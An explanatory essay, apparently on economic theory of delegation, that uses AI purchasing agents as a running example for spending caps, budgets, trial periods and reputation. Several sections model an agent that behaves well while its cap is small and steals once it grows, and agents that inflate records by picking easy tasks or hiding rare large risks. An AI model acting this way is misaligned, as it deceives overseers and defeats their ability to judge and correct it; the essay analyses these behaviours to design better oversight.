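The exact test of a promise of permanent freedom is whether keeping it is worth at least as much to the principal as breaking it and living with the consequences. When her only alternative is a freeze that gives her nothing now or later, this reduces to whether the agent is worth more than no agent. That simpler test can give the wrong answer when she has another option. In Li and colleagues' draft, breaking the promise is worth an average of 0.4 per period to the principal, because she can take the safe project once before the agent leaves. If the agent's favourite project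 were worth 0.2 to her, he would be worth more than no agent, but she would still break her promise.

### Refilling the account and checking large purchases

In Malenko's model, headquarters can commit to long-term rules and audit a project for a fee, but it never learns what a project earned. As in the purchasing example, the account refills at a rate that reflects the empire-building manager's discount rate, so she has no reason to rush to spend it. Headquarters still limits the opening balance, because a bigger account lets the manager benefit more at headquarters' expense.

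The manager pays for projects below a certain size from her account. If she thinks a project deserves more, she passes it to headquarters, which audits it. If the audit confirms her claim, headquarters pays the full cost and leaves her account untouched. If it does not, headquarters punishes her.

Headquarters does not charge audited projects to the account because the audit already stops the manager from exaggerating. A smaller balance would only distort her later investments. That distortion grows with project size, while the audit fee stays the same, so headquarters audits only large projects.

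The purchasing example suggests roughly where the threshold might lie. In present value, the firm is about $520 better off with $30,000 in the account than with $20,000, and about $3,500 better off than with an empty account. A $1,000 audit is therefore worth paying for to keep a $30,000 purchase off the account, but not a $10,000 one. The balance would cover either purchase, so the firm should start checking before the money runs out. Malenko reaches the same conclusion in his model.

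In one extension, headquarters can choose between several kinds of audit and uses the more accurate, more expensive ones for larger projects. A firm could similarly run an automated price check on medium-sized purchases and have a manager review the largest. In another, headquarters can verify what each project earned and refills the account according to the manager's performance. This resembles widening discretion based on a track record, except that good results bring a larger allowance rather than a permanent change in rank.

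Sometimes information arrives without an audit. *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (2026) considers a principal who faces a fully biased agent and allocates resources both before and after a public signal. A firm might likewise order a small batch from a new supplier and decide on the rest after delivery.

### A budget or a rising cap

A cap limits the size of each purchase but not the number of purchases. If the agent in the monthly example had a $10,000 cap, it would buy something every month, whether the purchase was good or bad. Raising the cap after a good record would give it no reason to be choosier. A budget would, because each bad purchase uses up money that the agent could have spent on a good one.

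A budget can also make use of an agent that is too biased for any cap to help. Suppose the agent in the single-purchase example wants to overspend by $60,000 each time. No cap helps, and the firm's typical error is about $28,900. Now suppose the agent knows what two purchases require and has $100,000 to divide between them. If they require $70,000 and $50,000, it spends $60,000 and $40,000. Because it wants to overspend equally on both, the fixed total cancels the bias, and the split depends only on the difference between the two needs. The typical error falls to about $20,400 per purchase.

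*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* gives conditions under which a single budget linking all decisions is the best arrangement. In this example, the budget's advantage grows with the number of purchases because high and low needs tend to balance out. With twelve purchases and a $600,000 budget, the typical error is about $8,300, which is about half the error under the best separate caps even for an agent that overspends by only $20,000. With two purchases, that agent's error would be smaller under the caps, at about $17,100.

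The calculation assumes that the agent knows all twelve needs before it spends anything. A purchasing agent that learns them one at a time has to guess how much to save, and it may run short in December or spend leftover money on things the firm does not need. The calculation also assumes that the bias is the same for every purchase. An agent that favours one supplier could send that supplier most of the money without exceeding the budget.

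A rising cap is therefore better when purchases are few, total needs are hard to forecast, or one large mistake would be ruinous. A budget is better when purchases are frequent and fairly small, and the agent's main fault is that it wants too much of everything. The agent must also prefer good purchases to bad ones and consider how much of the budget remains. If it ignores the future, the budget limits the total loss but doesn't improve its choices. A pre-authorized spending limit for AI agents, such as the one Anchorage documents for crypto payments, can reward restraint in this way only if the unspent amount carries over.

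A budget also commits the firm to less than a permanently higher cap does. If the firm raises the cap, it must accept larger purchases for as long as the agent keeps making them, and it may regret this if the agent wants to buy everything. With a budget, the firm has to honour only the current balance and its growth up to a ceiling. It can set that ceiling low enough that honouring the budget is always better than freezing it.

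## Delegating in order to learn

So far the principal has known what is wrong with her agent and has designed rules to deal with it, but principals often know less. A firm may not know whether a new market is worth searching, or whether the buyer it sends there is honest, and it may delegate partly to find out. A run of good results can be evidence about the task, the agent or both.

### Learning whether the task is worth doing

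Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, studies a principal who lets an agent try out a project of unknown quality. The agent knows more about its prospects than she does and wants to continue it longer. She cannot pay him for stopping, so she can only limit what he does.

Suppose a firm's buyer can deal with established suppliers, which earns the firm $1,000 a month, or search a new market for bargains. If the market is good, bargains turn up at random, on average one every two months, and each is worth $4,000 to the firm. If the market is bad, none ever turns up. Dealing with established suppliers is worth $1,000 a month to the buyer too, but a bargain is worth $8,000 to him because it also helps his career.

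Guo measures each side's enthusiasm by η, the extra income from a good project divided by the income from the safe work. Here η is 1 for the firm and 3 for the buyer. Each of them would give up when the probability that the market is good falls to

p* = r/(r + (λ + r)η),

where λ is the rate at which a good market produces bargains, 0.5 a month, and r is the discount rate, 0.1 a month.

The formula compares further searching with the safe $1,000. If the market is good with probability p, the firm expects $2,000p a month from bargains. It also has a 0.5p chance of learning that the market is good, which would raise its income by $1,000 a month from then on, a gain worth $10,000 today. The total is $7,000p, so searching stops paying when p falls to 1/7. The same calculation for the buyer gives $19,000p, so he wants to continue until p falls to 1/19.

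Each month without a bargain makes the firm and the buyer more pessimistic. After t such months, the odds that the market is good are e^(−λt) times their starting value. If both initially put the probability of a good market at one half, the firm would stop after about 3.6 months and the buyer after about 5.8.

If the firm knew the buyer's starting estimate, it could set a deadline of 3.6 months. In Guo's model, it does not. Suppose it knows only that the estimate is equally likely to be anything from 20% to 80%. A strict deadline would then waste the information of a buyer who has good reason to be optimistic, while a loose one would let every buyer search for too long.

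If the distribution of the estimates meets a certain condition, as it does in this example, the best rule is to set a single deadline and let the buyer stop whenever he likes before it. Here the deadline falls at about 3.9 months.

| Buyer's starting estimate | Firm would stop, if it knew the estimate | Buyer would stop | Buyer stops under the best deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
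| 25% | 1.4 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 3.6 months | 5.8 months | 3.9 months |
| 80% | 6.4 months | 8.6 months | 3.9 months |

The firm sets the deadline at 3.9 months by considering which buyers would still be searching then. Those buyers' starting estimates average 54%, and a firm that started with that estimate would also stop at 3.9 months. Pessimistic buyers stop on their own before the deadline, so it doesn't prevent them from searching longer than the firm would like. The deadline makes the most optimistic buyers stop too soon.

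In this version a single bargain proves that the market is good, so the deadline disappears. Suppose instead that bad markets also produce bargains, at a rate of 0.1 a month, so that a bargain is only encouraging. By Bayes' rule, each bargain multiplies the odds of a good market by five. It takes about four months without another to bring the odds back down, so each bargain extends the deadline by about four months. Guo gives Google Wave as a real case of a project under a deadline. Google cancelled the well-funded product in August 2010 after it missed a goal that executives had set.

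The firm extends the buyer's deadline after a success because the market now looks better, not as a reward. The buyer values bargains as much as he did before, so his success is no reason to give him more time in a different market. Likewise, a good year with one category of supplies may not justify giving purchasing software more discretion over others, because that category may simply have been easy.

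A period without news can also be encouraging. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) contrasts projects where breakthroughs reveal that the project is good with projects where breakdowns reveal that it is bad. If a bad market caused a costly failure every two months on average and a good one never did, 3.6 months without a failure would raise the probability of a good market from one half to 6/7. If instead a good market produced a breakthrough every two months on average and a bad one never did, the same period without a breakthrough would lower the probability from one half to 1/7. A firm therefore has to know whether to expect breakthroughs or breakdowns before it counts quiet months in an agent's favour.

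### Why the deadline needs no promise

The spending cap in the one-purchase example worked only if the firm could commit not to cut the agent's orders afterwards. Guo's deadline needs no such commitment. Hörner and Skrzypacz explain why with an example that is mathematically the same as the cap, except that the agent chooses a time.

Suppose the right moment to act is equally likely to be any point in a year, measured from 0 to 1. Only the agent knows the right moment, and he prefers to act 0.2 later. The principal's best rule lets him choose any moment up to 0.8, just as the firm's best cap was $80,000 out of $100,000. If he tells her to act at 0.7, she learns that the right moment was 0.5, but it has passed, so the best she can do is act at once. If he has said nothing by 0.8, she acts then without his advice, because 0.8 is the average of the right moments still possible.

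An agent who is biased towards acting early creates the opposite problem. If he tells the principal to act at 0.5, she learns that the right moment is 0.7, and she can still wait for it. Since he expects her to wait, he has a reason to conceal what he knows. To get him to reveal it, she would have to commit to following his advice. A firm also needs to commit when its buyer wants to give up on new markets too soon. Guo finds that the best rule for such a buyer is one the firm would later want to break.

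A firm that is unsure whether it can keep its word is therefore safer with an agent that tends to search too long. It can let the agent continue month by month and end the search at the deadline. To do this, it needs to see the results as they come in. Guo assumes that both sides observe every success and every choice of task, which is a strong assumption for a firm that sees only its software's signed contracts.

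### When the agent can walk away

In Guo's model, the principal can keep the search going for as long as she likes. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan 2022) lets the agent quit. Its main example is a drug company that pays for clinical trials, while a regulator decides how strong the evidence must be for approval. The company wants approval sooner than the regulator does and bears more of the cost of testing.

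If the regulator ran the trials herself, she would approve the drug once the evidence rose to a fixed level and reject it once the evidence fell to a lower one. When a company that can quit runs the trials, she starts with one standard for approval. If the results become so poor that the company would otherwise quit, she lowers the standard just enough to keep the trials going. She doesn't raise it again if the results improve, and she lowers it further only if the evidence reaches a new low. If the evidence becomes weak enough, she lets the company quit.

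For example, suppose the company gains the same from approval whether or not the drug works, and does not discount the future. The regulator begins by requiring a 90% probability that the drug works, and the company, given its costs, would quit when the probability fell to 30%. To keep it testing until the probability falls to 20%, the regulator has to lower the standard to about 77%. This raises the share of approvals that are mistakes from one in ten to nearly one in four. McClellan therefore predicts more mistaken approvals among drugs that took a long time to test.

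This scheme relaxes its standard after bad results, which is the reverse of giving an agent more freedom as its record improves. It does so because testing is costly for the agent. A customer might make similar concessions to a vendor that pays for a pilot of its purchasing software and can withdraw, but a firm that pays for its own tests has no such reason to relax its standard.

McClellan also considers a company that knows more than the regulator about the drug before testing begins. The regulator can offer a confident company a fast track with a low initial standard. If the results fall to a set failure level, the company may keep testing but must meet a much higher standard. A company that has exaggerated its confidence thinks failure more likely than an honest one does, so this threat makes it less willing to take the fast track. The regulator can therefore tell the two apart without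 charging either a fee.

### Handing over control to see how the agent uses it

In the models of Guo and McClellan, the uncertainty is about the project, and both sides know what the agent wants. In *Transferable control*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (2003) model a principal who does not know whether her agent will cooperate.

Their model has two stages. In the first, somebody must decide how to carry out a small assignment. A good agent is content to do it as the principal wants, and a bad agent would rather do it in a way that benefits himself. In the second stage, the principal decides whether to go ahead with a larger project that needs the agent's help, which she wants to do only if he is good.

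Suppose a bad agent who controls the small assignment gains $1,000 and costs the principal $2,000. The larger project earns her $10,000 with a good agent and loses her $20,000 with a bad one. A bad agent would gain only $400 from the larger project, so he prefers to take the $1,000 now even if doing so ends the relationship.

If she keeps control of the assignment, she learns nothing about him and should go ahead with the larger project only if the probability that he is bad is below one third. If she hands over the assignment, a bad agent reveals himself, and she loses $2,000 but avoids losing $20,000. Handing it over is worthwhile if the probability that he is bad is below 10,000/12,000, or about 83%.

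She could do even better if she could sign a binding contract about who controls the assignment. She would ask the agent whether he was good or bad. If he said "good", she would keep control and go ahead with the larger project. If he said "bad", she would cancel the project and give him a 40% chance of controlling the assignment. That chance is worth $400 to a bad agent, as much as he could gain by lying, so he tells the truth.

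| Probability that the agent is bad | Principal keeps control | Hands over control and watches | Binding contract based on his answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4,000 | $7,600 | $7,840 |
| 50% | $0 | $4,000 | $4,600 |
| 90% | $0 | −$800 | $280 |

The contract gives discretion only to agents who have admitted that they will misuse it. Without a court to enforce it, no principal would honor it, and a bad agent who expected this would claim to be good. Aghion and colleagues conclude that asking the agent about himself is then useless. The principal should instead hand over control unconditionally if the agent is likely enough to be good, and judge him by what he does with it.

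Their answer changes if the agent can pay. If a good agent values the larger project more than a bad one does, the principal can charge for it, and only the good agent will pay. If the bad agent values it more, as he might if he expected to profit at the principal's expense, she cannot use a charge to tell them apart and has to hand over control to learn anything.

A good agent in this model also has no reason to go against the principal's wishes for the sake of its reputation. But if agents are judged on results that depend partly on luck, even good ones may change their decisions to protect their record.

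### A trial can be too small or too easy to cancel

Aghion and colleagues' model shows how a firm can defeat the purpose of a trial by giving a new agent very little discretion, or by reserving the right to withdraw that discretion at any moment. A cautious firm would probably take both precautions.

If the principal can overrule the agent as soon as he misbehaves, a bad agent gains nothing from misbehaving. He will do what she wants and wait for the larger project, so she learns nothing about him. To learn about him, she has to give up control for long enough that he can profit from abusing it. Aghion and colleagues note that bank credit works this way. A bank can close a credit line later, but until then the customer decides what to spend.

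The trial must also be large enough to make a bad agent reveal himself. Suppose the small assignment consists of ten equal purchases, each worth $100 to a bad agent and costing the principal $200 if he abuses it. He stands to gain $400 from the larger project, so she has to hand over at least four purchases before he will abuse them. Handing over exactly four limits her loss to $800 and achieves the same result as the binding contract without requiring one. If she hands over only three, a bad agent behaves perfectly on all three and she learns nothing. If he is equally likely to be good or bad, she should then abandon the larger project, giving up an expected $4,600 to avoid the risk of losing $800.

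The trial can be smaller if the relationship may end anyway. With a 25% chance that the larger project never happens, the prospect of it is worth only $300 to a bad agent, and three purchases are enough to expose him. The trial must be larger if the agent can profit from misconduct only some of the time. If half of the opportunities turned out to be worthless to him, the principal would have to hand over eight purchases instead of four.

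### When a bad agent waits

Most schemes for widening discretion have more than two stages, which gives a bad agent many chances to wait. Suppose a firm multiplies an agent's spending cap by g after each clean period. A bad agent with discount factor δ earns nothing by behaving well, but it can steal the full cap once, after which the firm dismisses it.

If the cap is C, stealing now is worth C to the agent, and waiting one more period to steal is worth δgC. The agent therefore waits as long as δg is greater than 1.

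Suppose a cap starts at $1,000 and doubles each period up to a limit of $64,000. With δ = 0.9, gδ is 1.8. The agent behaves well for six periods and steals $64,000 in the seventh, a plan worth about $34,000 to it at the outset. This is mimicry, so the firm learns nothing about the agent from the six clean periods before the theft.

If the cap grows by 5% instead, gδ is 0.945. Waiting one period reduces the value of the theft from $1,000 to $945, and waiting ten reduces it to about $570. So the agent steals $1,000 straight away, and an agent that goes one period without stealing has shown that it is not of this type. The drawback of slow growth is that a good agent needs 86 increases to reach $64,000.

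Growth by a factor of 1/δ is the fastest that does not reward waiting, because it leaves the bad agent indifferent between stealing now and stealing later. If growth is slightly slower, the agent prefers to steal now.

| Bad agent's discount factor | Fastest growth that does not reward waiting | Increases needed from $1,000 to $64,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% per period | 6 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 19 |
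| 0.9 | 11% | 40 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 82 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 414 |

Exposing a patient bad agent this way is therefore very expensive, and the firm seldom knows how patient the agent is. The condition also conflicts with using discretion as a reward. To motivate a biased agent, as in the earlier ten-purchase example, the firm needs the agent to gain more by waiting than by acting on its bias now, but to identify such an agent, the firm needs it to gain less by waiting.

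Starting with a small cap does not help if the next step is too large. If the firm allows a single trial purchase under a $1,000 cap and then raises the cap to $64,000 in the next period, it learns nothing from the trial about an agent with δ = 0.9. Such an agent would reveal itself during the trial only if the trial cap were at least $57,600. The calculation is the same as for the four purchases out of ten in Aghion and colleagues' model.

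The limit on growth is tighter when the agent also gains from behaving well. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses a principal who sets the stakes each period and an agent who either cooperates or ends the relationship by betraying her. Cooperation benefits both of them in proportion to the stakes. If one period of cooperation gives the agent a fraction k of what it could gain by betrayal, the agent is indifferent between betraying her now and waiting a period when gδ equals 1 − k. With δ = 0.9 and k = 0.05, the cap can grow by at most about 5.6% per period, so the 5% scheme only just works.

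At k = 0.1, the limit on growth is zero. An agent with a higher k would never betray the firm under a constant cap, because future honest work is worth more to it than what it could take. Hua and Watson call such agents good. In their model, a good agent may have no scruples, and an agent that is bad in a short relationship might be good in a longer or better-paid one.

### Starting small

Research on the value of raising the stakes gradually began in the 1980s and took its present form with Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999). In his model, two partners, each unsure of the other, jointly set the stakes of their relationship and separately decide whether to cooperate or betray. According to Hua and Watson, that article and a second one from 2002 show that two good partners can always build lasting cooperation if they start small enough, no matter how unlikely they first thought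 it was that both were good.

Low stakes alone do not explain this result, because they reduce the gains from cooperation as well as the losses from betrayal. Starting low also lets the firm raise the stakes over many periods, so that bad agents can drop out a few at a time. Suppose the firm earns 5% of the cap from each period of good behaviour and loses the whole cap when an agent steals. It then at least breaks even in any period when no more than about one in 21 of the remaining agents steals.

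If half of all agents are bad, they can all drop out at that rate within 15 periods, or within 48 if nine in ten are bad. If the cap grows by 11% per period, a bad agent with δ = 0.9 is indifferent about when it leaves. To reach a final cap of $64,000, the firm would start at about $13,000 if half the agents are bad and about $400 if nine in ten are. A more suspicious firm starts lower and takes longer, but it doesn't have to accept an expected loss in any period.

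The firm must then keep to its schedule for raising the stakes. Hua and Watson describe an equilibrium in which every bad agent betrays the principal in the first period because the stakes will rise slowly over the next 29 periods. After one clean period, the principal knows that the agent is good and would like to jump to the highest stakes. But if bad agents expected the jump, they would wait for it, and a clean first period would not show that an agent was good. A manager who has just watched an agent pass its first test may see slow growth as needless caution, but if she skips ahead, she can't use the same test to tell whether the next agent is good.

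In another equilibrium, every bad agent waits until the stakes reach their highest level. As that moment approaches, the principal would rather hold the stakes steady for one more period, and then another. Hua and Watson look for equilibria in which she never wants to jump ahead or stall. When periods are short, they find essentially one, in which the stakes start low and rise gradually to their maximum. The agents with the most to gain from betrayal leave first.

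Keeping bad agents cooperating is sometimes worth more than identifying them. Hua and Watson calculate that if the principal loses more from a betrayal than any bad agent gains, she would ideally have them all betray her at the start. If she loses less than any of them gains, she would rather they waited until late in the relationship, because she benefits from their cooperation in the meantime. Theft of unrecoverable money or data would usually belong to the first case, while small overcharges that the firm can easily absorb may belong to the second.

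The discussion so far concerns agents who can choose to behave well. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) considers a buyer who places a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to find out whether it is able to fill a large one. An incompetent supplier cannot choose to perform competently at first and fail later, so the rate at which orders grow does not affect how it performs on the trial order. The buyer can therefore move directly from a trial order to a full one, provided the trial is a fair test. A trial order for 100 parts may not be, because a supplier that can make 100 good parts by hand may still be unable to make 100,000.

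A firm testing purchasing software therefore needs to decide which failing it is looking for. If it fears that the software misreads contracts, it will learn more from a short trial on contracts as complicated as the real ones than from a year of simple ones, and it can then raise the cap quickly. If it fears that the software behaves well only while the cap is low, it has to raise the cap slowly or use tests that the software cannot distinguish from real work. Economists have tested gradual schedules in laboratory experiments, where people face real temptations and have to guess how patient the others are.

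## How the need for a good record distorts decisions

An agent who depends on his principal's trust has to think about how each decision will look to her, as well as whether it is right. If bad agents often make a particular choice, a good agent may avoid it even when the principal would want him to make it. She then gets worse decisions and learns less about him from his record.

### The honest mechanic

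*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that this distortion can wipe out everything both sides stood to gain from each other. The agent in its model is a car mechanic, and Wolitzky (2024) explains the example step by step in *Reputation in Markets*. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Each customer comes once and can see which repairs he did for earlier customers, but not whether they were the right ones. A good mechanic has the same interests as his customers, while a bad one always replaces the engine.

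Suppose the right repair is worth $100 to the customer and the wrong one costs her $200. Customers think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so each consecutive replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. Customers stay away once he is more than twice as likely to be bad as good, which would happen after eight replacements in a row.

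Suppose he has replaced seven engines in a row and the next car also needs a new one. If he replaces the engine, he loses all his future customers. If he does a tune-up instead, he harms this customer but proves that he is not the bad type. With these payoffs, the tune-up is better for him if his discount factor δ is at least 0.75 and customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good.

The customer can also work out that after seven replacements, a good mechanic will give her a tune-up whatever her car needs, and a bad one will give her an engine. Each repair is right only half the time, so she expects to lose $50 and stays away. A seventh replacement would therefore ruin a good mechanic, so after six he has the same reason to do a needless tune-up. This argument applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though he is 99% likely to be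 honest.

If customers do not always hire a mechanic they know to be good, he may get some work. But Ely and Välimäki show that his average payoff still falls towards zero as he becomes more patient.

A purchasing agent could face the same problem if some agents always chose the most expensive supplier. After several purchases that required that supplier, an unbiased agent would have a reason to buy a cheap part that did not fit, to avoid looking biased.

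Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, look for the conditions behind this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and every policy that would attract them must carry some risk of making the mechanic look bad. The problem disappears if enough mechanics are honest regardless of the effect on their reputation. In the example, customers would always hire a mechanic they thought more than one-third likely to be honest in this way. Unbiased software that ignored its record would be an agent of this kind.

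Letting customers see whether the repair worked solves the problem only if the mechanic's diagnoses are perfect. Suppose an honest mechanic misdiagnoses one car in twenty. A bad mechanic is then 20 times as likely as an honest one to install a new engine that fails to fix the car. Two such failures in a row would therefore ruin an honest mechanic, so after the first he has a reason to avoid replacing engines.

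Ely and colleagues also prove that their result does not apply when customers can see the mechanic's whole policy, meaning what he would do for each diagnosis. A firm can come closer to seeing the whole policy with software than a customer can with a mechanic, because the firm can rerun the same purchase with different quotes.

### One firm instead of many customers

Each of the mechanic's customers cares only about her own car, so none will risk a bad repair to find out what he is like. Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can avoid the loss when they all have long-run objectives. But *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022) shows that a firm that uses the same agent every month may still suffer the loss.

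In their model, the principal decides each period whether to use the agent, and using him costs her something. The agent then has a good, risky or bad idea and chooses whether to act on it. The principal sees a success, a failure or no action, but never the idea. The agent bears no loss from failures and wants only to keep being used for as long as possible.

Suppose a firm spends $1,000 a month supervising an agent that looks for new suppliers, and its monthly δ is 0.9.

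| Idea | How often a good agent has it | How often a bad agent has it | Result if the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% of months | Never | The firm gains $10,000 |
| Risky | 30% of months | Never | 20% chance of gaining $10,000, 80% chance of losing $40,000 |
| Bad | 40% of months | Always | The firm loses $40,000 |

If the firm knew the agent was good, it could keep the agent permanently. The agent would have nothing to prove and no reason to act on risky ideas. The firm would earn $2,000 a month after paying for supervision, and those future earnings are worth $20,000 today.

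If the firm is not certain that the agent is good, it could try the agent for a month and keep it only if it succeeds. A good agent with a risky idea will then act on it, because a 20% chance of staying is better than none. Even if the firm is almost certain that the agent is good, it should expect to lose about $520 on this trial after paying for supervision. There is a 36% chance of a success worth $28,000, including future profits, and a 24% chance of a $40,000 loss.

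Deb and colleagues prove that when this simple trial loses money, no other trial can do better, however long or clever, provided that the firm does not always drop an agent as soon as it proves itself. The firm therefore never uses the agent. The relationship is worth $20,000 if the firm is certain that the agent is good, but nothing if the firm is 99.9% sure.

A longer trial gives an agent more time to wait for a good idea, but a trial of any length can reach a point where the firm will give up unless the next month brings a success. A good agent then gambles. A bad agent sometimes acts too, because if only good agents ever acted, acting would itself prove that an agent was good. At some such point the firm thinks no better of the agent than it did at the start, so it expects to lose money and would rather stop earlier, which makes the good agent gamble earlier too.

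The firm also cannot avoid a last chance by learning so slowly that it never becomes pessimistic enough to stop. Its opinion can stay almost unchanged only if successes are rare, and rare successes do not cover the cost of supervision.

The breakdown depends on how costly failures are and how much the firm values the future. If a failure cost $30,000 instead of $40,000, a firm that was almost certain of the agent would gain nearly $1,900 from the one-month trial. It would also run the trial if its δ were 0.95, because a proven agent would then be worth $40,000. The agent's patience does not affect the result.

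*Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) describes another breakdown with a long-lived principal, in this case a consumer who relies on a recommender that may lack expertise. The uninformed recommender's concern for its reputation causes the damage, which can occur even if an informed recommender cares only about the present.

### Why it can help to part after a success

Deb and colleagues' result depends on a refinement, an extra condition that excludes some equilibria. Whenever the principal first becomes certain that the agent is good, there must be some chance that she will use him again. Without this condition, the relationship can work. The condition seems mild, since few people would expect a firm to dismiss an agent just as it proved its worth.

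Suppose the firm is 90% sure that the agent is good and offers it nine months of work regardless of its results. The agent then has nothing to gain from gambling and is free to act only on good ideas. The firm expects to earn $1,700 a month, a present value of about $10,400 over the whole contract. The firm couldn't offer a tenth month on the same terms, because after nine months without a success it would expect to lose money.

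The contract violates the refinement only at the end. The firm must let go an agent that has its first success in the ninth month, even though the agent has just proved itself. If the firm made an exception, every good agent without a success would gamble in the ninth month, and the contract would begin to unravel.

The ending can last without a court to enforce it because each side expects the other to stop. The firm has no reason to pay for an agent that will do nothing, and the agent has no reason to act if the firm will not use it. As with the empty spending account, the arrangement fails if the agent expects the firm to start again.

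Deb and colleagues compare it to term limits for politicians. In this model, term limits work because they remove politicians who have proved to be good, which is what people often object to. A politician who could win another term by succeeding would have a reason to try policies that will probably fail.

Deb and colleagues also construct a trial that lets some successful agents stay. In the first month, a success earns a permanent place and a failure ends the relationship. An agent that does nothing gets a second month, in which a success again earns a permanent place but a failure carries no penalty. If it still has no success, it works one final month and then leaves, regardless of how that month goes. A good agent turns down risky ideas in the first month, because it has a better chance if it waits, and gambles in the second. The final month offsets what the firm loses from this gambling.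 Deb and colleagues compare that month to the extra year that universities often give professors who are denied tenure.

In the example, this trial is worth about $6,700 to the firm, less than the nine-month contract, but it gives a good agent about a 55% chance of staying permanently. The trial's advantage grows when both sides are very patient and failures are costly enough that the problem persists, because a few months of work are then a tiny part of what the relationship could be worth.

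Bonuses do not prevent the breakdown. A bonus for success makes gambling more attractive, and the firm has no reason to pay a bonus after a failure if it is about to end the relationship. Making the agent pay for failures would work. Software can't pay, but its vendor could reimburse the firm for its losses. The vendor may also have the most reason to gamble, since it designs the software and wants the customer to renew.

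Longer commitments can help for the same reason. Deb and colleagues cite the technology magazine *Wired*, which began charging for subscriptions and found that the articles that attracted subscribers were often those that took more time and effort to produce. A publisher that depends on clicks has more reason to publish weak articles. Similarly, a vendor of purchasing software may face more pressure to show quick results when a customer can cancel every month than when the customer has an annual contract.

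### Choosing easy tasks

An agent can also protect its record by avoiding work that might spoil it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose giving more authority to AI agents with good reputations, and imposing mandatory oversight and limits on transaction values on agents that have earned little trust. They warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

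Suppose half of a firm's purchases are routine, such as printer paper, and half are difficult, such as custom machinery. The software may refer any purchase to a manager, and the firm scores the software on the share of the purchases it makes itself that pass a later review.

| Agent | Routine purchases that pass | Difficult purchases that pass | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent that handles everything | 99% | 80% | 89.5% |
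| Poor agent that handles everything | 97% | 50% | 73.5% |
| Poor agent that handles only routine purchases | 97% | None attempted | 97% |

A firm that promotes agents with a 95% pass rate will promote a poor agent that avoids every difficult purchase and hold back a good one that attempts them. If the promotion raises the poor agent's spending cap, it may start buying machinery. This can happen even if the agent isn't seeking promotion, because its vendor may have tuned it to avoid anything doubtful, or cautious managers may have sent it only easy work.

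The obvious remedy is to adjust each agent's score for the difficulty of its purchases. If the usual pass rate is 98% for routine purchases and 65% for difficult ones, the firm can score each agent by how far it is above or below those rates. The good agent is 8 percentage points above them on average, while the poor agent that sticks to routine purchases is 1 point below.

But somebody has to decide which purchases are difficult, and the agent often knows more about that than the firm does. If the score relies on the agent's own description of a purchase, the agent can make an easy one sound hard. If it relies on broad categories, the agent can choose the easiest purchases in each category. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single reputation score with credentials for particular skills, issued by other parties. That would stop a record of buying printer paper from counting towards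 buying machinery, but an agent could still choose the machines that are easiest to buy.

Assigning purchases at random removes the agent's choice of task, but the firm may want the agent to pass on purchases it cannot handle. The firm could let it pass but require it, in a random tenth of those cases, to state which contract it would have signed. A manager would then make the actual decision. The firm would learn something about the agent's judgement on difficult purchases without letting it sign the contracts, but would not see how the agent's preferred contract would have turned out. The agent might also choose differently when its answer has no consequences.

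If refusals don't count against an agent, it can refuse hard deals and build its record on easy ones, but if they do, a good agent has a reason to go ahead with a risky deal, much as in Deb and colleagues' model. The firm can partly solve this problem by auditing a sample of refused deals and counting only the wrong refusals against the agent.

Such audits have to judge a refusal on what the agent could have known at the time. A reviewer who learns that a competitor made money on a deal the agent refused may wrongly call the refusal a mistake, and an agent that expects this will accept too many risky deals. Like the log of quotes, the audit will miss suppliers that the agent never approached. The mechanic's example suggests that even a fairly accurate audit may leave a good agent with reason to fear making the right choice.

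### Small gains and a rare large loss

An agent that accepts every task can still produce a misleading record if it takes risks that rarely show up in its results. In *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) study this problem among fund managers. They find that it is very difficult to design performance pay that rewards managers who can beat the market without also rewarding those who can't.

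Suppose a skilled manager beats the market by 10% every year. An unskilled one can make a fair bet each year that gains 10% with probability 10/11 and loses everything with probability 1/11. He adds nothing on average, but he has a 62% chance of matching the skilled manager's record for five years. An investor who sees only the returns cannot tell the two apart until the bet fails. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* describes bets with very rare, large losses as especially suitable for passing off luck as skill.

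A purchasing agent could do something similar by giving up protection that the firm seldom needs. Suppose it saves $1,000 a month by dropping a supplier's guarantee of replacement parts. Each month there is a 1% chance that the supplier fails, which would cost the firm $150,000 without the guarantee. On average, the agent's choice costs the firm $500 a month. But there is a 79% chance that the supplier won't fail for two years. The agent could then show a saving of $24,000, while a more careful agent that kept the guarantee would have no saving to show.

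If the firm promotes whichever agent has saved more, it will usually promote the one that exposes it to greater risk. If the promoted agent then makes ten times as many purchases of the same kind, the expected loss rises to $5,000 a month. The agent may be choosing the lowest price because the firm measures prices but not the value of guarantees, without intending to deceive anyone.

Delaying judgement helps when bad purchases become apparent fairly soon. The firm can wait until the goods have arrived and the contract has ended before it counts a purchase as good. Tomašev and colleagues also propose lowering an agent's reputation when somebody discovers an error, even after the dispute period has closed.

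Waiting is much less useful against a 1% monthly risk. The firm would have to wait almost six years for an even chance of seeing the supplier fail, and a good agent would spend those years under a low cap. The threat of later punishment may not deter a gambling agent either. At a monthly δ of 0.9, a demotion five years away has less than 0.2% of the weight of an immediate one. Foster and Young find that unskilled managers can still collect substantial fees even when investors postpone payment, claw back bonuses or impose penalties.

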